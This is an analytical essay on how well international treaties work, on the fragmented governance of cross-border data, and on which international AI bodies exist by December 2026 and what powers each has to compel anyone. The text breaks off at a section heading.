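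Carbon dioxide emissions have risen since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was set up in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about the climate. Hundreds of researchers, mostly unpaid, review the published studies, and delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments then approve a summary line by line. This is slow and gives cautious governments a chance to soften the wording. But it also makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to them.

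The IPCC cannot recommend policies, let alone order them. Its first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that produced the UN climate treaty two years later, and its reports have informed every major climate agreement since. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, though they might have been higher still without the IPCC. The ozone negotiators also relied on panels of scientists, but they had trade limits, a fund and an industry that could sell substitutes. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing the gas in refrigerators, so even the same trade limits and fund might not have been enough.

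| Regime | What it asks | How it checks | What a violator faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare and destroy all chemical weapons, and make no more | Inspectors at weapons sites and chemical plants | Loss of voting rights; referral to the Security Council | 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed; Syria hid weapons and used them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same for biological weapons | Voluntary cooperation and members' own reports | A complaint to the Security Council | A vast Soviet programme went on for almost 20 years |
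| Civil aviation (ICAO) | Meet minimum safety standards or report the difference | Audits of governments | Other states may restrict its airlines | Deaths per boarding down by over 95% since about 1970, for many reasons |
| Financial Action Task Force | Pass and apply laws against money laundering | Reviews by other countries' officials | Public listing, which deters banks and investors | Much better laws; little sign of less laundering |
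| Montreal Protocol | Phase out ozone-destroying chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | Help first, then possible loss of rights; trade bans for outsiders | More than 99% phased out |
| IPCC | Help to assess the science | Expert and government review of the reports | Nothing | Broad agreement on the science; emissions still rose |

### The average treaty

People often cite these six because they are well known, so their results may not be typical of treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to pool the evidence on treaties' effects. Hoffman says in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 had enough detail for the team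 to combine their results.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security showed no significant benefit overall, and a few appeared to do harm. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them for breaking them.

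The team also compared four features of treaty design. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no measurable difference. Only enforcement had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance work better, and Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in those fields are probably not worth the effort without it. If they are right, most of the milder proposals for AI would achieve little.

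But the evidence for this is thin. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 of more than 250,000 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. The analysis's findings about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depend on two environmental treaties. It included no security treaty with enforcement provisions, so it cannot show whether enforcement helps in security treaties.

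Finding no significant benefit also doesn't prove that a treaty failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. To combine very different outcomes, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high Z-statistic is strong evidence of some effect, but the effect may be small. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century would hardly show up in such data, however valuable it was.

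The hardest problem is knowing what would have happened without a treaty. Researchers usually compare members with non-members, or the same countries before and after they joined. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO and the Montreal Protocol, so there are few non-members to compare. Where membership does vary, a treaty can look more effective than it is because the states that join are those that would have complied anyway, as may have happened with the nuclear treaty. It can also look less effective than it is if governments with bad records rush to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection is a problem but argue that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still change what they do.

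The review also found that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement provisions. It counted only specific penalties from a court, committee or other legal authority as enforcement, so a country raising its tariffs on a treaty violator would not qualify. Trade partners can nearly always retaliate this way, which may be why trade treaties need formal penalties less than other treaties do.

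The review also found larger effects around the time of signing than at ratification, and none when a treaty came into force. The team thinks the negotiations themselves change minds, because officials meet, campaigners get involved and newspapers pay attention. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty mostly records that decision.

### When compliance is easy

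Lawyers who study treaties have often been more optimistic, since states keep most of their promises. In the 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that punishment had little to do with this. They thought that states that break a rule have usually misunderstood it, lack the money or skill to follow it, or face changes beyond their control. They therefore favored clearer rules and practical help over threats, which they saw as costly, likely to cause resentment and effective mainly against weak states.

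Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which promises to make. States may keep their treaties without being punished because those treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes, which might be because it has switched to easier music. They define a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it.

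They use tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A 5% cut is safe if each country responds to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Even if the response is to end the deal permanently, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%. Both might gain from a deeper cut, but no available threat would be enough to deter cheating.

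Arms control offers some evidence that countries cheat more on treaties that require more of them. The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers roughly where it was. The next one, in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%, much as both sides had planned. The naval treaty of 1922 required more, and its members cheated more. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it suspected.

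Oil tankers provide a better test, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anybody could watch, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water, to keep the water from picking up oil. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and detain it if it did not, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive and took up cargo space.

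Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. They cite research, including an early paper by Barrett, suggesting that countries were ready to make most of the first cuts anyway. This may be fair to the 1987 text, but the treaty later became much deeper. Most of the effort by China, India and other poorer countries came after the article appeared, and Barrett himself later gave the trade limits much more credit. The protocol shows that a shallow agreement can be a useful start, provided members can add to it as the task becomes cheaper.

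Downs and colleagues admit that their argument has limits. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done without a treaty, so "depth" is always an estimate. Some deep agreements have lasted with little enforcement, such as the cuts in nuclear missiles at the end of the Cold War, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes these hard to interpret. Downs and colleagues even think that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But governments know much less about how to produce such changes deliberately than about how to threaten penalties.

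The biological weapons treaty fits the argument well. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States had almost nothing left to give up and complied with the ban. The Soviet Union still wanted the weapons, and the treaty gave it no reason to stop pursuing them.

### Did any of them need authority above the states?

None of these regimes had its own police or could force its way into a country, but a few made binding decisions in narrow areas. ICAO's rules for flight over the high seas bind every member, without the usual right to opt out, because no state owns that airspace. OPCW members outvoted Syria and Russia to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. The Security Council ordered Syria to disarm, but the order worked as far as it did because American aircraft were ready to strike and Russia, unusually, agreed.

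More often, the pressure came from countries that controlled something others wanted, such as a large market, airspace or access to banks. FATF began with 16 members and the Montreal Protocol with about two dozen signatories. In both cases, a fairly small group wrote the rules and then made it hard for others to ignore them. This fits the Hoffman review's finding that treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to do better. The drawback of this approach is that most of the world had little say in rules it later had to follow. Funding helps, as the ozone fund did, because it gives poorer countries a reason to join besides the fear of exclusion.

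The approach works best on medium-sized countries with a lot to lose, such as Thailand or Pakistan. It works poorly on North Korea, which is already cut off, and on great powers, which are too important to exclude. A world authority with its own force might in theory do better against a great power, but none of these regimes tested that. Such an authority would still have had to find the Soviet laboratories. Success depended at least as much on there being something outsiders could observe, such as stocks of nerve agent, ballast tanks or gases in the air.

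These regimes could also survive some cheating. Syria kept chemical weapons for more than a decade after it promised to destroy them all, and illegal CFC production went on for years before scientists noticed. People died in Syria as a result, and the ozone layer will recover slightly later, but neither violation caused the treaty to collapse or threatened the whole world. For AI dangers of similar size, such as fraud or most cyberattacks, the record suggests that inspections, trade pressure and money could reduce the harm considerably without a global government. The record is much less reassuring about dangers for which even one hidden violation would be unacceptable.

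## Who governs data across borders, and what international data bodies have been proposed?

Data is much harder for outsiders to monitor than ballast tanks or gases in the air. A customs officer can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but a company can send a million medical records abroad in seconds and keep the originals. No world body governs these transfers, and companies instead follow a mixture of national laws, regional agreements and trade deals.

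Cloud companies keep copies of the same file in several countries, so several governments can claim authority over it. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 by requiring companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data regardless of where they store it. EU privacy law restricts such disclosures, so a company may be unable to obey both laws.

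The same record can also fall under privacy law, which protects the person it describes; security law, which is meant to keep it from foreign spies; and trade law, which is meant to let businesses move it freely. The United States, which long campaigned against barriers to data flows, has since 2025 restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health, location and genetic data to China and five other countries.

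### The present patchwork

The EU has the most influential rules. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, personal data can move freely to a country if the European Commission finds that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. Fewer than 20 countries and territories have such a finding, called an "adequacy decision". To send data anywhere else, a company usually signs a standard contract with the recipient and checks that local surveillance laws would not override the contract's protections. The Commission can withdraw an adequacy decision. Countries adjust their rules to get one, as Japan did in 2019 when it accepted extra safeguards for European data.

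The EU's top court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. A lower EU court upheld a third in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for letting staff in China view European data remotely.

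The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger, has had a binding data protection convention since 1981. Its 55 parties include Mexico, Senegal and Uruguay. Each must pass a data protection law, but the convention leaves enforcement to national authorities. A stronger version, with a committee to assess whether members comply, opened for signature in 2018. By 2025 it had a little over 30 of the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect.

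Russia joined the convention in 2013 and a year later passed a data localisation law, which requires companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia. It blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. India's central bank has a similar rule for payment data, and China requires a government security review before a company exports the personal data of more than a million people in a year. These laws are easier to enforce than most international rules because they apply to servers and companies on the state's own territory, but storing data in one country does not prevent anyone from keeping another copy elsewhere.

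Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" in 2019 as an alternative to localisation. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the declaration that launched talks on it. The G7 has since passed much of the practical work to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. There, officials and companies compare rules and look for ways to make them compatible. In 2022 OECD members agreed on non-binding principles for when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies, the issue on which the transatlantic arrangements failed.

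Some trade agreements, including the Pacific pact known as the CPTPP and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbid most restrictions on data flows, with exceptions for legitimate public policies. One government can take another to a dispute panel over violations. The WTO has no comparable rules. In 2023 the United States dropped its support for WTO language on data flows because it wanted "policy space" to regulate large technology companies, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub.

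A more modest agreement survived the WTO talks. It would ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between more than 60 members, who hope to bring it into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). A similar moratorium had covered the whole WTO since 1998, but members failed to renew it in 2026. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that an October meeting did not resolve the matter.

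### One record on its way into a model

Suppose a woman in Germany writes about her epilepsy, under her own name, on a German patients' forum. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and she can ask the forum to delete the post. If the forum backs up its files with an American cloud company that has joined the current transatlantic arrangement, the transfer is lawful. If the forum hires a support firm in India, which has no adequacy decision, the forum needs the standard contract. In both cases a German regulator can fine the forum for breaking these rules.

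Now a company outside Europe copies the forum's public pages to train an AI model. The transfer rules do not cover those pages, because the EU's top court ruled in 2003 that publishing something on a web page is not a transfer abroad, even though people abroad can read it. That case concerned a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about colleagues online. The GDPR can still apply directly to the company that copied the pages, but only if its use of the data relates to serving people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. A developer with no European users may well fall outside the GDPR.

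Even when the law applies, regulators may be unable to enforce it. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet for face recognition. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, but it has no office in the EU, disputes their authority and has apparently not paid. In January 2025 Italy's regulator blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek after the company told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. Blocking a chatbot can stop Italians from entering more data, but it does not remove any data from the model.

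Data is even harder to correct once a model has been trained on it. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, warned in a brief for UN negotiators that data can be difficult or impossible to remove from a trained model and may carry over into later versions. Prompts that users type into a finished model are easier to control because the operator can delete them. European regulators concluded in 2024 that they could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model. However, they cannot recall open weights that people in other countries have already downloaded.

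The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data also warned that training may move to places with the weakest protection. Gaps in protection already exist. India's 2023 data protection law does not cover publicly available personal data, according to *Data Governance for Development* (2026), a paper from ODET, the UN's digital technology office. If the woman had posted on an Indian forum, Indian law might not have protected her from the same copying.

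### Proposals for an international body

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political consultancy Eurasia Group, proposed a World Data Organization in *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now* (2019). The United States, Europe, Japan and other democracies would set common rules on AI, privacy, intellectual property and citizens' rights. Bremmer hoped that China would eventually join to keep its access to Western consumers. That incentive resembles the trade pressure behind the Montreal Protocol, but Bremmer described the enforcement mechanism only as a way to mediate disputes. He also conceded that the United States and Europe have very different views on privacy and government surveillance, so the founders would have to resolve that disagreement before they could put pressure on other countries.

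Other proposals are less ambitious. CIGI (2022), a Canadian think tank, suggested a Data Standards Task Force to create a single zone where trustworthy data could move freely between like-minded countries. Canada could launch it through its existing trade agreements. The version published by the Global Solutions Initiative presents the task force as an alternative to a new UN data body, which American officials had little interest in. SCMP's *A World Data Organisation needed to avoid rules-based disorder* proposes upgrading existing institutions first, including the WTO.

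*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, includes a scheme for governing AI training data. Yacine Jernite and colleagues, members of an international project to build an open language model, proposed this Data Governance Structure for language data. Institutions that hold text, people with rights over it and researchers who train models would share responsibility. A Data Stewardship Organization would develop management plans, access restrictions and legal scholarship. The structure's strength is that it would govern data before training, while the data can still be withdrawn. But its influence would depend on controlling access, and a developer could ignore it by copying text from the open web.

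In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a global AI data framework. A UN agency, perhaps the one that drafts model commercial laws, would lead work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it. The body also suggested data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people who supply it, and marketplaces for anonymised data.

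| Proposal | Members | Powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremmer's World Data Organization | Democracies first, China later | Set common rules and settle disputes | Mediation; outsiders risk losing market access |
| Data Standards Task Force | Like-minded countries | Develop standards for a shared data zone | Possibly through trade agreements |
| Data Governance Structure | Data holders, rights holders and researchers | Manage language data and set terms of access | Contracts and refusal of access |
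| Global AI data framework | Open to all states through a UN process | Draft standards and model contracts | Each state, if it adopts them |

The World Data Organization opened in Beijing on 30 March 2026 as a non-governmental body. It shares the name Bremmer used but is hardly the organisation he wanted. According to SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”*, it had more than 200 members from over 40 countries, and nearly 70% of the members were companies. But in October, a Chinese news report by Hu and Zhao (2026), *世界数据组织航运贸易数字化专业委员会成立*, put the membership at just over 100. The organisation plans to research policy, collect rules from around the world, train people and certify data flows.

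Comparing the World Data Organization to the WTO is misleading, because states do not negotiate binding rules at the new body and no panel there can rule against them. The chair of the UN's science and technology commission nevertheless welcomed it as a way for countries to take part in decisions on global data governance, according to Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). SESEC thinks China wants to use it to promote data sovereignty and gain influence over technical standards. Bremmer had proposed his version partly to counter a Chinese alternative.

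### The UN's slow progress

In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, UN members asked for a working group on data governance instead of adopting the advisory body's data framework. The group has 27 governments and 27 members from business, universities, civil society and the technical community. It covers common principles, compatibility between national systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows across borders.

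The group spent its first two meetings, in May and July 2025, mostly on its terms of reference. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the United States argued that data governance belongs at the national level and that the group should only share information and help countries build skills. It also wanted every published text, including summaries of disagreements, to require consensus, which would have let any member block a record of its own dissent. The group agreed instead that the chair could describe unresolved disputes in a note, without saying which side had the majority.

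An early plan from the secretariat of the UN working group on data governance (CSTD, 2025) allowed for at most five meetings, ending in April 2026. At the sixth meeting, in June, the draft report was still at a very early stage and members were far from consensus, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026). The final draft was due on 31 August, but UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) lists another session on 4 and 5 November to prepare the report, which will contain only recommendations. The group has not strictly missed its deadline, because it must report to a General Assembly session that runs until September 2027.

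Governments will also review the Compact in 2027. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that a little-noticed decision about the review's scope may largely determine the UN's role in governing technology.

### Can states agree on rules without agreeing on what data is for?

The working group's trouble supports the common objection that governments want incompatible things from any world data body. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. China puts state oversight and security first, and the United States wants to stay free to set its own rules. Many poorer countries want a share of the money that foreign companies make from their citizens' data. As with a disputed AI pause, stronger enforcement would not settle the disagreement.

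Supporters of narrower rules reply that states can cooperate on a particular use of data without a common philosophy. In November 2026, members of the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, agreed to tighten the standards for exchanging weather, climate and water data, according to WMO (2026). That is an easy case because every country needs forecasts and temperature readings don't compromise anyone's privacy.

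Governments with very different ideas about privacy share sensitive personal data about bank accounts. More than 100 jurisdictions, including China and the EU countries, send each other information every year about accounts that foreign residents hold, under a standard that the OECD developed. They share it because they all want to collect taxes, and the standard limits how they can use it. The United States has not joined and uses its own system.

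Technical work is also less contentious than ethics. Maas and Villalobos cite von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. Technical standards are still not neutral because, as Schoemaker points out, countries that did not write a standard bear the cost of adapting to it. The Beijing organisation's new shipping committee has the useful and fairly narrow goal of getting countries to recognise each other's electronic trade documents, but Hu and Zhao report that it also hopes to produce a "Chinese solution" for others to copy.

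Narrow rules might also help with sharing the benefits of data. Once a developer has mixed thousands of datasets, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to the product. ODET describes a South African speech dataset that avoids this problem by charging for access up front, without a world body having to decide what the data is worth. African researchers use it free, and everyone else pays a fee that goes toward collecting more local data.

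The most promising narrow rule for AI is probably a common record of where training data came from, which both the UN advisory body and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data recommend. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Governments could agree on a format and then apply their own privacy and copyright laws to the information disclosed. But developers have more reason to hide their sources than meteorologists have to hide rainfall data, so somebody would have to check the records. A detailed enough record might show the woman in Germany that a developer had used her forum, but whether she could do anything about it would still depend on where the developer did business.

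## What international AI institutions exist in December 2026, and what can they compel?

The EU is the only international body that can fine a developer for breaking rules written specifically for AI, and it can do so only if the developer does business there. Governments have created several other AI bodies since 2024, and leaders and companies have signed declarations, but these either leave enforcement to each member or have no enforcement. No AI institution can send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre without the host government's permission, or make either country stop training a model.

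### The EU's power over firms

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates high-risk uses such as hiring and credit checks.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models matter most for threats that cross borders. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

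The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rest of the Act is taking effect more slowly than planned. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

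| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

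A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law and show that it does in some other way. Developers also have some reason to apply the European tests to models they sell elsewhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. The EU therefore has influence outside its territory, much as the United States does through its control of chips.

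This influence has large gaps. The Act exempts military and national-security uses and most research before release. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a model it had never offered in Europe, the Commission would probably have had no power over the model beforehand. It also could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded. The Clearview case suggests that it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

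### A treaty short of ratifications

The Council of Europe opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks, and give people a way to complain. The treaty covers public authorities, but each government may choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. It leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security.

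When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories to its AI treaty, including Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, which signed under President Biden. A signatory is not fully bound until it ratifies the treaty. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, but the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

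The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) said in a commentary on 24 August that nobody had ratified the treaty. He overlooked the EU's ratification, but his statement suggests that no individual state had ratified it by then. The treaty cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it is almost certainly not yet in force. Once it is, governments will report to a conference of the members, which can discuss a government's poor record but cannot impose penalties.

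### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, the business news outlet Yicai quoted China's foreign ministry as saying that WAICO had 38 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States or any EU country.

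The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its agreement mostly describes the organisation's tasks, which are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train officials and engineers, support open-source development, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. In Magliveras's account, the only specific duty on members is to pay an annual contribution, based on the Universal Postal Union's scale. Magliveras mentions no duty to test models or report accidents, no inspectors and no penalties. A member can leave on a year's notice.

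The voting rules are stronger than one might expect from such a mild agreement. The Council, on which every member sits, tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes would then be enough. If only three states ratified, two of them could decide for everyone. (Magliveras calculates that a single vote would do, but one is not two-thirds of two.)

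It is unclear how far WAICO's decisions would bind a member that voted against them. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty. But the agreement refers to coordinating rules and building consensus, and a government that joined to get training and cheap technology would probably resist an order to change its laws.

WAICO may have more effect through what it supplies. In August, the Slovak think tank CEIAS (2026) published *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of expert comments. In it, Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a container for work that China already does with individual countries. China has promised developing countries AI training, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the infrastructure and models that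 countries adopt than through documents.

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN's newest AI bodies grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that its advisory body on AI published in September 2024. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training officials, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office within the UN. It considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend creating one yet.

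The General Assembly set up the first two in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there with evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also announced a child-safety pledge, a fund and a plan for more openness about AI's environmental effects.

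Hickok and colleagues, whose advocacy group had proposed a panel of this kind, see the two bodies as signs of growing international agreement. Magliveras is much more critical and points out that the UN is not even discussing a general treaty to regulate AI. The panel could still inform negotiations, as the IPCC does on climate. But neither body supervises anyone, and governments can ignore both without breaking any rule.

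### Government testers

Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in 2023 to find out what new models could do. A year later it joined the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU in a network of such institutes. Members share testing methods and run joint exercises, such as checking whether a test gives the same result in different languages. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The network removed "safety" from its own name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

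These institutes have some of the technical skill that an international inspectorate would need, but not the legal powers. They generally test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, who can refuse. They need no permission to test open-weight models, including those from China, which does not belong to the network. In 2025 the American institute tested DeepSeek's models this way and found that attackers could hijack agents built on them far more easily than agents built on leading American models. Because a rival's institute has an obvious interest in such a finding, the result would carry more weight if a Chinese or neutral laboratory had repeated the tests.

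### What leaders and companies have promised

Only a few arrangements include both leading AI powers, the United States and China, and one is a direct agreement between them. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the two countries announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it.

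Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick explanation through the channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack. But Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's one-page statement on the summit was also light on details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Until the two governments settle this, either could stay silent about an accident without clearly breaking its promise.

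Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). That seems broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is also harder to check, because an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell how carefully an officer had considered a machine's advice.

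Ten days earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

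A summit in Barbados on 23 November produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which was mainly about money and access. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of compute, and asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

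At the same summit, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight". He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for the overseers (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres cannot require any of this, and his term ends this month. He said he would pass the advice on to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen.

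In September Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The code leaves compliance largely to the companies, although American regulators might be able to sue a company for deceiving customers if it publicly promised to follow the code and then did not. That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, so voluntary restraint again faces the prisoners' dilemma.

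| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Firms that offer AI in the EU | Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission and national authorities | Fines or removal from the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories by June 2026 | AI use consistent with human rights | Each state, then a conference of members | Discussion and criticism, once in force |
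| WAICO | 38 founding members | Cooperation and annual dues | Nobody | No known penalty |
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members | To discuss the evidence | Nobody | Nothing |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared testing methods | The institutes test the models they can get | Nothing |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Two governments | Talks and contact about incidents | Nobody | Nothing specified |
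| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Incident alerts and some outside testing | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No legal penalty |
| Bridgetown Call | Summit participants | Support for investment in poorer countries | Nobody | Nothing |
| American code of conduct | US technology companies | To follow the code | Largely the companies | No legal penalty under the code |

### What governments want

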